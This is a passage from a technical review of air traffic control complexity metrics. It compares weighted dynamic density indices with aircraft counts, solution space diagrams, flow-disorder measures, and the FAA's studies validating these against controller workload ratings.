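| Altitude changes | 0.88 | 0 | 5 × 0.88 = 4.40 |
| Conflicts at 25–40 miles | 1.85 | 0 | 2 × 1.85 = 3.70 |
| Neighbors at 5–10 miles | 1.18 | 0 | 3 × 1.18 = 3.54 |
| Dynamic density | | 9.48 | 29.80 |

The mixed sector scores about three times as high on the index as the steady one. One aircraft can contribute to several terms, so an aircraft that is climbing while turning adds 0.79 + 0.88 + 2.17, or 3.84, almost as much as five aircraft in steady flight.

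Every term is a number of aircraft, so the weights are easier to compare than those in the index that Lai and Zelinski used. The regression predicts logged events, so each weight estimates how many more events come with one more aircraft of that kind. The study counted each radio message and its reply as two events, so an instruction to turn and the pilot's acknowledgment would account for nearly all of the 2.17 weight for a turn. Altitude changes may have a much smaller weight because a long climb can require only one instruction but be counted as an altitude change in several consecutive samples.

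The aircraft count has the smallest weight in the formula, but the regression established its effect more firmly than that of any other predictor. Its weight was almost six times its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate may be off because the sample is limited, while no other weight exceeded four times its own. The weights for altitude changes and for neighbors within 5 miles fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the team kept them provisionally.

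Laudeman and colleagues had decided in advance that the index would be a weighted sum. In such a sum, a turn adds 2.17 whether the sector holds 5 aircraft or 15, although a controller has to check the turn against more traffic when the sector is full. The Lincoln Laboratory model allows for this kind of effect by letting conflict work grow with the square of the number of aircraft. A weighted sum also produces odd equivalences at the extremes. The mixed sector's score of 29.80 equals that of about 38 aircraft in steady flight, more than double the FAA's old ceiling of 18.

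### Controllers' weights against fitted weights

The team also tried asking controllers for the weights. Sixty-five controllers at the Oakland center rated the work an aircraft requires in each situation from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant the work of accepting and handing off an aircraft that needs nothing else, and 5 meant the work of the most demanding flight, other than an emergency, that a controller handles in average traffic.

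| Term | Controllers' average rating | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict within 25 miles | 4.00 | 0.10 |
| Conflict at 25–40 miles | 3.00 | 1.85 |
| Altitude change | 2.94 | 0.88 |
| Speed change | 2.45 | 0.15 |
| Neighbor within 5 miles | 2.45 | 1.02 |
| Heading change | 2.40 | 2.17 |
| Conflict at 40–70 miles | 2.11 | 1.85 |
| Neighbor at 5–10 miles | 1.83 | 1.18 |

Controllers rated conflicts within 25 miles as the most work, but the regression gave them almost no weight. Laudeman and colleagues suggested that the data contained too few such conflicts. Controllers normally deal with converging aircraft before they come that close. If so, the low weight reflects how well controllers did their jobs rather than how hard close conflicts are.

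The published statistics do not fit this explanation well, though it is sensible. If close conflicts had been much rarer than those at 25–40 miles, their weight should have had a much larger standard error, but both standard errors, calculated from the report's figures, are about 0.71. That is large enough for chance to account for much of the gap between the weights of 0.10 and 1.85. The way controllers' activity was measured may also have contributed. By the time two aircraft are 25 miles apart, the controller may already have given the necessary instructions and be watching to see whether they work. Watching is stressful and takes attention, but it produces few radio calls for an observer to log.

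Whatever the cause, removing the term gives the formula a serious flaw. Two aircraft on converging paths add 3.70 to the score through the conflict term while they are 26 miles apart. At 24 miles that 3.70 is gone and nothing replaces it, because the formula has no term for closer conflicts and the neighbor terms exclude aircraft in conflict. The score therefore drops as the aircraft get closer. The neighbor terms produce a smaller reversal, raising the score by 0.32 when two aircraft that are not in conflict drift from 4 miles apart to 6. Both reversals break the condition, which Masalonis and colleagues later set out, that moving an aircraft farther from all the others should not raise a complexity metric. Equal weights avoid both problems.

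The comparison on the 365 held-out samples also gives little reason to abandon equal weights. The correlation with controllers' activity was 0.71 for the regression weights, 0.67 for equal weights and 0.65 for the controllers' own weights, which correspond to 50, 45 and 42 percent of the variation explained. Fitting the weights gained about five percentage points over equal weights, far less than the 22 points that the equal-weight index had gained over the aircraft count. The two gains come from slightly different comparisons, because the report does not give a held-out figure for the count alone.

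Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing what to count. Each term is a number of aircraft that tends to rise with the controller's activity, so a sample with many turns, climbs and conflicts scores high under any reasonable set of positive weights. This helps the case for an index, since an equal-weight version needs no fitting.

The choice of weights still affects how different two sectors appear. In the worked example, the mixed sector scores 26 and the steady sector 12 with equal weights, a ratio of about 2. With the controllers' weights, which assign 1 to each aircraft, the scores are 47.79 and 12, a ratio of about 4. A correlation cannot show which ratio is right, because it measures how closely an index rises and falls with activity, and doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

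The held-out samples came from the same four high-altitude sectors as the samples used for fitting, so they do not show how well the weights would work elsewhere. Laudeman and colleagues thought speed changes, for example, might matter a great deal in low-altitude sectors, where arriving aircraft slow down to land. They considered it premature to discard any of the eight terms before testing the index in other settings.

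### What the rival indices added

NASA had also funded a competing index based on the controller's thinking. Wyndemere, a contractor in Boulder, Colorado, presented it in *An Evaluation of Air Traffic Control Complexity* (1996). Wyndemere argued that earlier studies had measured mainly physical work because mental work is hard to observe. It added that under free flight, controllers would spend more time monitoring, so their visible actions would be an even poorer guide to the demands on them. The same argument applies to the measure that Laudeman and colleagues used two years later.

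Wyndemere's researchers drew up a list of possible factors, refined it through interviews, and had controllers in focus groups assign the weights. They then ran simulations with controllers under both current and free flight procedures and revised the index to better match the controllers' perceptions of complexity. Its fourteen factors included the angle at which aircraft converge, the presence of other aircraft near a conflict, knowledge of intent, and how close a conflict is to the sector's boundary, where resolving it may require help from the neighboring controller.

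Wyndemere wanted managers to use the index to compare ways of simplifying traffic before it arrived. In one example, its researchers moved the boundary between two neighboring sectors at the Denver center and recalculated the complexity of each. RTCA's proposal for flexible sectors had a similar aim.

In 2001, Chatterji and Sridhar produced another NASA index, which has 16 variables. Kopardekar and Magyarits list them: the number of aircraft; how many are climbing, cruising and descending; six measures of horizontal and vertical proximity; three measures of the time remaining before conflicts; two measures of how much speeds vary; and the difficulty of resolving conflicts given the angle at which the aircraft cross. The time measures avoid some of the problems of fixed distance bands, because a controller has much less time when two aircraft 30 miles apart are flying toward each other than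 when one is slowly overtaking the other.

In *Using Neural Networks to Explore Air Traffic Controller Workload*, Chatterji and Sridhar also abandoned the weighted sum and used a neural network to translate features of the airspace into workload ratings. A neural network learns from examples how its inputs combine, so it can represent a turn that matters more in crowded airspace. However, a traffic manager cannot look at a single weight to see how much each turn or climb adds to the score.

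Some evidence suggests that the added flexibility gains little. In *Subjective Air Traffic Complexity Estimation Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Andraši, Radišić and colleagues used an automated search to find the best network for estimating complexity as controllers judge it, and concluded that neural networks performed about as well as linear models. This result, like the small gain from fitting weights in the Denver study, suggests that the choice of inputs matters more than the method of combining them.

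The FAA and its contractor Titan Systems developed a third set of variables. Some describe conflicts in more detail. One reflects how hard it is to notice that two aircraft are converging when their paths meet at a shallow angle. Another compares the distance between conflicting aircraft with the required minimum, and another reflects how many maneuvers remain available to resolve the conflict. Two more use aircraft's distance from the sector boundary before a handoff to estimate the work of coordinating with other sectors. The set also includes the square of the aircraft count, which lets estimated difficulty grow faster than the number of aircraft while keeping the index a simple weighted sum.

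Kopardekar and Magyarits compared all four sets with controllers' ratings at four centers. The table groups the variables by what they describe.

| What the variables describe | Laudeman and colleagues | Wyndemere | Chatterji and Sridhar | FAA and Titan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and density | Aircraft count | Count; count divided by usable airspace | Aircraft count | Two density measures; squared count |
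| Movement | Changes of heading, speed and altitude | Changes of heading and altitude | Numbers climbing, cruising and descending; variation in speed | None |
| Proximity | Neighbors at two ranges | None outside conflicts | Three horizontal and three vertical measures | None outside conflicts |
| Conflicts | Number at three ranges | Number, angle, nearby aircraft, closeness to boundary | Time remaining; difficulty from crossing angle | Shallow convergence, separation, room to maneuver |
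| Boundaries and coordination | None | Aircraft near the boundary | None | Two measures based on distance before handoff |
| The sector itself | None | Headings compared with the sector's long axis | None | Volume; facility; high or low altitude |

Some indexes in the comparison differed from their original versions. Wyndemere's had ten variables by then and no longer included intent. The index credited to Laudeman and colleagues had also changed: as Kopardekar and Magyarits define them, its three conflict terms count aircraft that are currently near each other horizontally and at similar altitudes, whether or not their paths are predicted to meet. Two aircraft flying side by side 30 miles apart at the same altitude would count under this definition, but not under the one used in Denver.

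## The case for measuring airspace structure and room to maneuver

Some researchers object that a weighted index gives every turn the same number of points, wherever it happens in the sector. They argue that the same maneuver can be easy or hard to handle, depending on whether the traffic follows patterns the controller knows and how many ways remain to resolve a conflict. Some of their measures need no workload ratings.

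### How controllers simplify traffic

In the early 2000s Jonathan Histon, R. John Hansman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) observed and interviewed controllers at air traffic control facilities. They concluded that controllers do not treat each aircraft as a separate problem. Many flights cross a sector along a few usual paths, called standard flows. When an aircraft joins one, the controller already knows roughly where it will turn or descend and which other flow it will meet. Controllers also group aircraft that they can handle together, and they watch the critical points where flows merge or cross.

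Controllers can reduce the number of checks they make by watching a critical point. Suppose ten aircraft fly at one altitude and similar speeds in two streams that cross at a fixed point. The controller can order the aircraft by when they will reach the crossing and check the nine gaps between them instead of all 45 pairs. This would not work if the same ten flew direct routes that crossed in many places.

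A conflict is easier to handle where the controller expects it, even when the geometry is identical. For example, two aircraft might converge at right angles over the usual merge point, while another two converge at the same angle, distance and speed 40 miles away. The controller routinely checks the merge point for conflicts and has a standard solution for them, but would first have to notice the conflict between the second pair. The formula fitted to the Denver data would add the same 3.70 points for either pair.

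Histon and Hansman therefore distinguished the complexity of a traffic situation from "cognitive complexity", the complexity of the mental model a controller uses to manage it. An analyst cannot measure cognitive complexity from radar data alone, but also needs to know the sector's standard routes and how its controllers use them. Site visits are a good way to discover controllers' strategies, but they do not show how much work each strategy saves.

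### Which aircraft controllers marked as difficult

A later MIT study, Li and Hansman's *Experimental Studies of Cognitively Based Air Traffic Control Complexity Metrics* (2009), tried to measure complexity for individual aircraft. Student controllers at Daniel Webster College worked simulated traffic, then looked at screenshots of situations they had handled and marked the highly complex aircraft.

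The students were more likely to mark an aircraft if it was close to another, near bad weather, on course for a future conflict, or off the standard routes. A weighted index could easily count the first three. The fourth supports the argument about familiar flows, but an aircraft may be off its route because the controller has already turned it away from traffic or a storm. In that case, the students may have been marking the original problem. Students have also had less time than working controllers to learn a sector's patterns, so familiarity might matter more to experienced controllers.

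One of the two experiments simulated a proposed system in which traffic managers could shift whole routes to avoid weather. The students took longer to accept handoffs under this system, but Li and Hansman found no other significant change in performance or reported workload. A newly drawn route may therefore give a controller much of the benefit of an old one, although finding no significant difference does not prove that the two are equal.

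Li and Hansman proposed using such findings in a Modified Aircraft Count, which gives each aircraft its own complexity value, adds these values, and adjusts the total for features of the sector. With invented values of 0.8 for an aircraft on a standard route and 1.5 for one off it, ten aircraft would total 8 on standard routes and 15 off them. The measure is still a sum, but a climb can add less to it when the aircraft is on a familiar path. Calculating it requires a map of each sector's standard routes as well as radar data, and Li and Hansman studied its factors only in simulations.

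### Headings and speeds that remain open

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands measure how many safe choices of heading and speed an aircraft has left. Their solution space diagram plots every combination the aircraft could fly as a ring, where direction from the center shows heading and distance from the center shows speed. The inner and outer edges mark the aircraft's slowest and fastest speeds. Software shades the combinations that would bring the aircraft too close to another.

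To find the shaded area for one neighbor, the software draws a circle around the neighbor with a radius equal to the required separation, then draws two lines from the first aircraft that just touch the circle. If the first aircraft's velocity relative to the neighbor points between those lines, the two will pass closer than the required separation. The software then adds the neighbor's velocity to the relative velocities in this cone to get the headings and speeds at which the first aircraft would pass too close.

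Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 450 knots. Aircraft B is 40 nautical miles north and 40 miles east of it, at the same altitude, flying west at the same speed. Both will reach the same point in 5 minutes and 20 seconds. To stay 5 miles clear of B without changing speed, A must turn about 10 degrees to the left or right. The conflict blocks about 20 of the 360 degrees of heading, or 6 percent. If nobody acts until each aircraft is 20 miles from the crossing, A must turn about 20 degrees, and the blocked share is 11 percent. The blocked share rises smoothly as the conflict gets closer, while the score from the fitted Denver formula drops once the pair is within 25 miles.

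An additional aircraft, C, blocks headings from 20 to 50 degrees to A's left. C does not conflict with A's present course, so the count of predicted conflicts between A and its neighbors stays the same. But when B is close enough to require a 20-degree turn, C leaves A with a choice between turning 20 degrees right and 50 degrees left. If C instead blocked only headings that B already blocked, A's options would not change. The effect of an extra aircraft depends on where the others are, which a sum with a fixed weight per conflict cannot represent.

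The diagram needs each aircraft's position, velocity and speed limits, but no workload ratings. The basic two-dimensional version leaves out climbs and descents, which are often a simple way to resolve a conflict.

### The Delft comparison with dynamic density

Earlier studies had found that the average blocked share of the diagram correlated with workload ratings. Mercado and Borst (2015), in *Context-Dependent ATC Complexity Metric*, objected that such an average gives all aircraft equal weight. An aircraft that has just entered the sector counts as much as one that needs an instruction immediately.

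One proposed composite measure is designed for rerouting aircraft. It counts pairs of aircraft that will pass within 15 miles of each other in the next 10 minutes, and adds the average blocked area for pairs that will pass closer than that. It separates pairs that will pass within 5 miles into those going the same way, those crossing and those meeting nearly head-on. The last term is the count of heading changes from Laudeman and colleagues' dynamic density index.

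Nine air traffic management experts from Delft tested the measures in a low-fidelity simulation. All had taken an introductory course in air traffic control, but none was a controller. Each worked eight scenarios, four in each of two sectors, on a simulator that ran at four times normal speed. They could change headings and speeds but not altitudes. They regularly rated their workload from 0 to 100, which produced 1,512 ratings.

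Mercado and Borst used a statistical model that separates the variation explained by a measure from consistent differences between participants and between scenarios.

| Measure | Variation in ratings explained by the measure itself |
|---|---|
| Average blocked area of the diagram | 16% |
| Aircraft count | 17% |
| Dynamic density, equal weights | 21% |
| Dynamic density, Denver weights | about 27% |
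| Dynamic density, weights refitted to the new ratings | 31% |
| Composite measure | 37% |

The blocked area alone did no better than the aircraft count. The composite did best. In the model that used it, differences between scenarios accounted for only 3.4 percent of the variation, compared with 11 to 17 percent for the versions of dynamic density. Mercado and Borst took the lower share as a sign that the composite would need less adjustment from one sector to another. When they included the differences between people and scenarios in the total explained, however, refitted dynamic density explained 0.8 percentage points more of the variation than the composite.

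The SSD Composite's advantage also comes less from the diagram than its name suggests. The weight on turning aircraft was more than 16 times its standard error and the weight on converging pairs was 9 times its standard error, while no weight on a diagram area reached 4 times. The two best-established terms are therefore counts, which would fit easily into a weighted index. The number of turning aircraft is also a circular predictor here, because participants had to turn aircraft to do their work.

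The comparison favored the composite in other ways. Mercado and Borst designed it for the task they simulated, and the ban on altitude changes left one of dynamic density's terms with little or nothing to count. They also fitted the composite's weights to the same ratings they used to judge it. By contrast, the Denver weights had been fitted to controllers' activity in different airspace 17 years earlier, yet they explained only about 4 percentage points less of the variation than weights fitted to the Delft ratings. Mercado and Borst called their work a pilot study and recommended a larger one with actual controllers.

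### The work that one more aircraft would cause

A sector may be calm but have little room for another flight. In the Georgia Institute of Technology doctoral thesis *Describing Airspace Complexity*, Lee (2008) measured complexity by how much the aircraft would have to maneuver if one more arrived.

The calculation starts with the positions and headings of all aircraft at one moment. Software adds an aircraft at a point on the sector's boundary, flying in a chosen direction, and finds a set of turns that keeps all the aircraft separated. The total of those turns, in degrees, is the control activity for that arrival. Repeating the calculation for every entry point and direction produces a complexity map, a contour chart of how hard each possible arrival would be to accept.

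Lee compared two simulated sectors, A and B, each with eight aircraft and no conflicts. An average arrival would require 6.6 degrees of turns in Sector A and 10.4 in Sector B, and the worst possible arrival would require 49 degrees in A and 79 in B. Counts of aircraft and of predicted conflicts would be the same for both sectors.

Some aircraft in Sector B contributed much more to control activity than others. Lee added the aircraft one at a time, from west to east. With two aircraft, the worst arrival required 47 degrees of turns. The third raised this to 73, and the next five together added only 6 more. Such jumps occur partly because turning one aircraft away from the arrival can put it in conflict with another, which then also has to turn. Much of the control activity in Sector B came from these secondary conflicts.

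A complexity map can also help traffic managers decide where to restrict entry to a sector. In Sector A, an aircraft entering from one point on the southeastern boundary would require 35 degrees of turns, while one entering 30 degrees farther around the boundary, at the same angle to the center, would require none. A manager could close the difficult stretch of the boundary and leave the rest open. Lee noted that this could make the neighboring sector harder to manage, because aircraft there would lose an exit.

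The values depend heavily on how the software resolves conflicts. Lee tried three methods, and the last is perhaps the closest to current practice.

| Method | Average turns, A | Average turns, B | Worst case, A | Worst case, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve all conflicts together with the smallest total turn | 6.6° | 10.4° | 49° | 79° |
| Turn one aircraft at a time | 8.2° | 14.9° | 73° | 151° |
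| Turn one at a time, only when aircraft are close | 19.7° | 25.7° | 236° | 414° |

Sector B is harder than Sector A under every method, but its average is 1.8 times Sector A's under the second and 1.3 times under the third. The score therefore depends on both the traffic and the method used to control it. With the two methods that turn one aircraft at a time, removing an aircraft can raise the control activity for some arrivals, so the measure can break Masalonis and colleagues' condition that adding an aircraft should not lower complexity.

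Lee also used the method to compare pairs of routes that crossed at different angles, averaging over 100 traffic samples for each. Routes crossing at 150 degrees required more control activity overall than routes crossing at 30 degrees, mainly because the aircraft already on them came into conflict more often. New arrivals, however, caused more control activity at 30 degrees. A designer would therefore have to choose between making the present traffic easier to manage and leaving room for more.

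No controllers took part in these tests, and Lee deferred validation with operational staff to later work. The simulated aircraft all flew at the same speed and altitude and changed heading instantly. Sectors A and B held 28 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles, compared with peaks of 1 to 5 across whole US centers. The maps also changed quickly: in 1,000 random samples with only four aircraft each, the control activity for a given arrival changed by an average of 0.28 degrees in one second and 11.65 degrees in one minute.

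### Disorder in the flow of traffic

Daniel Delahaye, Stéphane Puechmorel and colleagues in France measure how well organized traffic is without using workload ratings or a method of resolving conflicts. They treat aircraft as particles carried by a current, then look for the current that best matches the aircraft's positions and velocities.

A case with one dimension shows the idea. Suppose all the aircraft are on one straight track and the current has the form

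velocity = a × position + b

If every aircraft flies east at 450 knots, the best fit is a = 0 and b = 450. Velocity is the same everywhere, so the aircraft keep their spacing. If two aircraft 20 miles apart fly toward each other at 450 knots each, velocity falls by 900 knots over 20 miles, so a is −45 per hour. They will meet in 1/45 of an hour, or 80 seconds. If one is instead 20 miles behind the other and flying 40 knots faster in the same direction, a is only −2 per hour and they will meet in half an hour. A negative a means that the aircraft are converging, and the more negative it is, the faster they are converging.

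In more dimensions, the single coefficient *a* is replaced by a table of coefficients, which can also represent traffic that curls around a point. This matters near airports, where procedures require aircraft to turn. *A new air traffic complexity metric based on dynamical system modelization* proposed separate geometric measures for curling traffic near airports and for disordered velocities en route.

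A single linear current gives one value for the whole area. *Air Traffic Complexity Map based on Non Linear Dynamical System* (Puechmorel, Delahaye and colleagues, including Hansman and Histon, 2004) uses a more flexible current that matches every aircraft exactly and can vary from place to place. *Air Traffic Complexity Versus Control Workload* describes a related version that calculates Lyapunov exponents at evenly spaced points. The exponents measure how quickly two imaginary aircraft that start almost together would move apart or closer if the current carried them. High values on the resulting map indicate areas to avoid or watch carefully.

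The main advantage is that the calculation needs only positions and velocities, which radar already provides, so researchers can apply it to any airspace without recruiting controllers. The drawback is computing time. *Parallel complexity computation based on dynamical systems* reports that running the calculations one after another is too slow for real problems, and proposes running many at once.

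Puechmorel and colleagues used real radar data to map northwestern France, but they did not quantify how the measure relates to complexity. *Air Traffic Complexity Versus Control Workload* reports a workload predictor based on the measure, which its developers validated on real operational airspace. Such validation is better evidence than a simulation of invented traffic, but it does not show that traffic managers made better decisions with the map. *Air Traffic Complexity Map Based on Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) presents a new linear version of the approach.

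If a measure is built without workload ratings, it is also unclear what its values mean to a controller. One way to find out is to compare the values with decisions that facilities already record. *Selection and evaluation of air traffic complexity metrics* describes a comparison of 27 published indicators with actual decisions to split or combine sectors, on the assumption that these decisions partly reflect workload. This evidence is indirect because staff shortages or shift changes could also influence when a facility splits a sector.

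Measures of disorder also conflict with the argument from familiarity. Two standard flows that cross at a well-known point may score as disorderly, although the controller finds them routine. Unfamiliar traffic may score as orderly because the aircraft happen to fly in similar directions. Unless an analyst adds information about the usual routes, these measures give the same geometry the same score on or off them, as the Denver formula does.

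### What weighted indices already include

Supporters of weighted indices can reply that the Denver formula is only the simplest of them. Kopardekar and Magyarits compared four sets of variables, and the later ones already include terms for the sector's size and shape, the angle of a conflict and the room left to resolve it.

A weighted sum can include structural measures as additional terms, such as the blocked area of the solution space diagram or the control activity that one more aircraft would cause. Mercado and Borst's composite is a weighted sum, and its strongest predictor comes from dynamic density. The software would calculate how the aircraft affect each other before the index applied any weights, so adding the terms would not lose that information.

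The reply is weaker on familiarity because none of the four sets records whether an aircraft is on a standard route. Wyndemere's term for alignment with the sector's long axis is a poor substitute, since an aircraft can fly parallel to a busy route without being on it. Adding a count of off-route aircraft would be fairly simple if analysts identified the usual routes from past radar tracks, but they would have to update those routes whenever the airspace changed. Li and Hansman criticized existing complexity metrics for needing calibration in each sector under its actual procedures, but a measure of familiarity would also need local data.

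## Whether complexity indices track controller workload better than counts

The best evidence for the weighted index comes from two studies that asked controllers for ratings instead of logging their actions. Kopardekar and Magyarits collected ratings of recorded traffic at four en route centers, and a later team had Cleveland controllers work simulated traffic. In both studies, an index fitted the ratings better than the aircraft count. The size of its advantage is harder to establish, partly because the index could be fitted to the data more flexibly than the count and because it is unclear what the ratings measured.

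### Replays from four centers

The FAA's technical center in New Jersey led the field study. After a trial at the Denver center in October 1999, the team recorded 72 half-hour samples of traffic from 36 sectors at the Atlanta, Cleveland, Denver and Fort Worth centers. It had also planned to include Los Angeles. Kopardekar recalled in *Enabling Large-scale Beyond Visual Line of Sight Small Drone Operations* that he was flying there on September 11, 2001, when his plane had to land in Kansas, and the team never collected the data there.

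Seventy-two controllers and supervisors watched replays of the samples. Every two minutes, each rated the traffic from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very hard). According to Masalonis and colleagues, the participants also judged whether the traffic needed one, two or three controllers. Six people rating each replay 15 times gives 6,480 complexity ratings, the total that Kopardekar reports.

MITRE's software calculated the complexity variables from the FAA's national traffic data, which updated each aircraft's position once a minute. The team chose this source because the MAP alert already used it. Kopardekar and Magyarits acknowledged that more frequent radar data would have been more accurate.

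They used 60 of the replays to fit weights by regression and kept 12 for testing. They fitted each of the four indices separately, then a combined index that could use variables from all four. The combined index reached an R of 0.624, compared with 0.479 for the aircraft count. The corresponding R² values are about 0.39 and 0.23, so the combined index accounted for 16 percentage points more of the variation in the ratings.

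Both figures come from the 60 replays used for fitting, where adding terms cannot lower R². This also explains why the combined index beat each of its four components in every comparison, since a regression on all the variables always fits the data at least as well as a regression on only some of them.

The index also had an advantage that has little to do with how aircraft move. The equation for the count was

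rating = 1.970 + 0.165 × aircraft

The count regression predicts a rating of about 4 for 12 aircraft in any of the 36 sectors, large or small. The FAA and Titan variables in the combined index included the sector's volume, its center and whether it was a high or low sector, so the index's baseline could vary between sectors. Traffic managers don't use the count as the regression did, because each sector has its own MAP. A fairer comparison would have tested the index against the count as a share of the sector's MAP, or against a count equation with a separate baseline for each sector.

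### The 12 replays held back for testing

The held-out replays were not used to fit the index, so fitting does not inflate its accuracy on them. For these replays, Kopardekar and Magyarits reported that 62.7 percent of the index's predictions were within one point of the actual rating. This understates its accuracy because the percentage is based on all 1,080 ratings, including 205 cases that their table lists as missing.

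| Index's prediction | Cases | Share of all 1,080 | Share of the 875 usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the rating | 250 | 23.1% | 28.6% |
| One point off | 428 | 39.6% | 48.9% |
| Two or more points off | 197 | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| Missing | 205 | 19.0% | |

Among the usable cases, about 77 percent of the predictions were within one point of the rating, but that is an easy standard on a seven-point scale. A formula that always predicted 3 would meet it for every rating of 2, 3 or 4. *Relationship of Sector Activity and Sector Complexity to Air Traffic Controller Taskload* (Manning and Pfleiderer, 2006) reanalyzed the Atlanta and Fort Worth samples and found that only 29 percent of the ratings were above 4. Always predicting 3 would therefore have been within one point of up to 71 percent of those ratings, depending on how many were 1.

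The direct comparison with the count is more informative. On the held-out replays, the index had a smaller average error than the count and a smaller root-mean-square error, which penalizes large misses more heavily. The table implies that the index was off by about one point on average. Its smaller errors on these replays are evidence that the index's lead was not only an effect of fitting.

However, the evidence comes from 12 half-hours of traffic. Six people rated the same traffic at each moment, and the traffic changed only partly between ratings. If the index happened to suit one replay, its predictions of up to 90 ratings would improve together. The test also used sectors from the same four centers, so it could not show how well the index would work at other centers.

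### Differences between centers

The FAA and Titan variables tracked workload best when Kopardekar and Magyarits pooled all four centers, but other sets did better at particular centers. The indices fitted best at Denver and worst at Cleveland, so the team suspected that the indices lacked some variable important at Cleveland.

Kopardekar later gave the range of results across different groups of sectors and raters. In the best case, the combined index had an R² of 0.84 and the count 0.63. In the worst, the index had 0.32 and the count 0.13. The index led by about 0.2 in both cases. R² differed more between groups of sectors and raters than between the index and the count, and the count in the best case explained almost twice as much of the variation in the ratings as the index did in the worst.

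Masalonis and colleagues used the same ratings to test whether a much shorter index would work and whether each center needed its own version. They reduced 41 metrics to 12 and fitted a model that estimated the probability of each possible rating. They scored the model by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual ratings. For example, a model that gave two actual ratings probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 would score 0.2, the square root of 0.04. A model that treated all seven ratings as equally likely would score 0.14.

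They then removed one metric at a time, which never lowered the score by more than about a tenth at any center. Speed changes, altitude changes, the angle at which aircraft converge, and the number of other aircraft near a conflict made almost no difference anywhere. Density mattered more at Cleveland than elsewhere, perhaps because it varied more there. One of the 12 metrics was the sector's MAP, so even this complexity model relied partly on the aircraft-count threshold that local staff had set.

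Fitting the model separately to each center improved its predictions by a statistically significant amount in every comparison except the complexity ratings at Denver. The practical gains were small, and Masalonis and colleagues thought a single set of metrics would be good enough to begin with. Toy (2015), however, in *Complexity Metric Comparison Study for Controller Workload Prediction*, treated the weights of a dynamic density index as valid only for the sector that supplied the data, and noted that setting them for a new sector would take many trial runs.

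### The Cleveland simulation

Kopardekar, Schwartz and colleagues (2009) did a second study, *Airspace Complexity Measurement*, partly because of Cleveland's poor results. They also wanted controllers to handle the traffic instead of watching it, and the FAA had since reduced the required vertical separation at high altitudes, which gave controllers more levels to use and might have changed what made traffic difficult.

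Six Cleveland controllers and one supervisor took part in a simulation at the FAA's technical center. The controllers averaged 18 years' experience, about 12 of them at Cleveland, and worked sectors they knew, one low (Mansfield) and two high (Ravenna and Bellaire). The team built four scenarios of about 75 minutes from recorded traffic, adding aircraft to widen the range of complexity, and ran each one twice. A fifth scenario, with flights rerouted around weather, ran once. Every five minutes, a keypad prompted each controller to enter a rating from 1 to 7. The nine runs produced 693 ratings.

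| R² at Cleveland | Low sectors | High sectors | All sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier replays, aircraft count | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Earlier replays, index | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Simulation, aircraft count | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Simulation, index | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The index again did better, with an R² of 0.69 against 0.46 for the count. But changing the study conditions improved the fit more than changing the measure did. The count's R² was 0.33 higher in the simulation than in the replay study, while the index's lead over the count in the simulation was 0.23. The count in the simulation even did better than the index had in the replays.

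Kopardekar and colleagues suggested that the count improved because the simulation used more accurate position data and because the raters were controlling the traffic themselves. Either change would help any measure based on traffic. If the recorded count is sometimes off by one or two aircraft, it will agree less well with the ratings, and the regression will underestimate the effect of each aircraft. In the simulation, one more aircraft added 0.39 points to the predicted rating, more than twice the 0.165 points it had added across the four centers.

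The added traffic may also have helped by making the count vary more. Because the data, the raters' task, the traffic levels and the set of sectors all changed at once, the study cannot show how much each contributed.

The index's lead also partly reflects differences between sectors. One of its terms is sector volume, which has only three possible values when there are three sectors, so it partly serves as a label that gives each sector its own baseline. The count equation has no such term. Mansfield provides a check because it was the only low sector and its volume never changed. There the index led the count by 0.14, less than the 0.23 for all sectors together. Some advantage remains within a single sector, but its size is uncertain.

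Kopardekar and colleagues tested their model on all 693 ratings, which they had also used to set its weights, whereas the four-center team held some runs back for testing. They had also chosen the model's 17 variables from an initial 52 by stepwise regression, which keeps or discards variables according to their statistical significance. At a 5 percent threshold, two or three of 52 irrelevant variables would be expected to pass by chance. The model's R² would therefore probably be lower than 0.69 on new traffic. The count's R² of 0.46 would probably fall less, because it depends on only two fitted numbers.

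About 94 percent of the model's predictions were within one point of the actual rating, but the errors generally grew as the ratings rose. Kopardekar and colleagues thought this was because most ratings were low and few were high. An overload warning depends on predicting the high ratings, and a model can be accurate on average because it predicts quiet periods well while still missing the busiest ones.

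### Why climbing aircraft lowered the predicted rating

Ten of the 17 weights in the Cleveland model are negative. One is easy to explain, since more airspace gives a controller more room, but several others seem to have the wrong sign.

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Aircraft in the sector | +0.316 |
| Climbing aircraft | −0.517 |
| Aircraft with predicted horizontal separation under 8 miles | +0.446 |
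| Aircraft with a neighbor within 5 miles | −0.406 |
| Aircraft with a neighbor at 5–10 miles | −0.151 |

If a climbing aircraft enters the sector and no other term changes, the predicted rating falls by about 0.2 (0.316 − 0.517), implying easier traffic. This breaks the first of the four conditions that Masalonis and colleagues set for a sensible metric, that adding an aircraft should not reduce complexity.

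As in the Denver formula, the neighbor terms wrongly raise the score when close aircraft move apart. If the distance between two aircraft grows from 4 miles to 6, both move from the group with a weight of −0.406 to the group with a weight of −0.151. If nothing else changes, the predicted rating rises by 2 × (0.406 − 0.151), or about half a point.

Such weights can arise when the inputs to a regression rise and fall together. Here is an invented example with four samples of traffic.

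| Aircraft | Climbing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |

The samples with more climbing aircraft have higher ratings. With 2 climbing the average is 2.5, and with 4 it is 3.5, so a regression on climbing aircraft alone gives each one a weight of +0.5. When the regression also includes the total number of aircraft, the equation that fits all four samples exactly is

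rating = 0.5 × aircraft − 0.5 × climbing

The weight on climbing aircraft has changed sign. The total now accounts for the difference between samples with few and many climbing aircraft, so the weight describes only the difference that remains between samples with the same total. In real traffic, few samples differ in only one respect, so this remaining difference can depend on a handful of cases or on something the model does not include.

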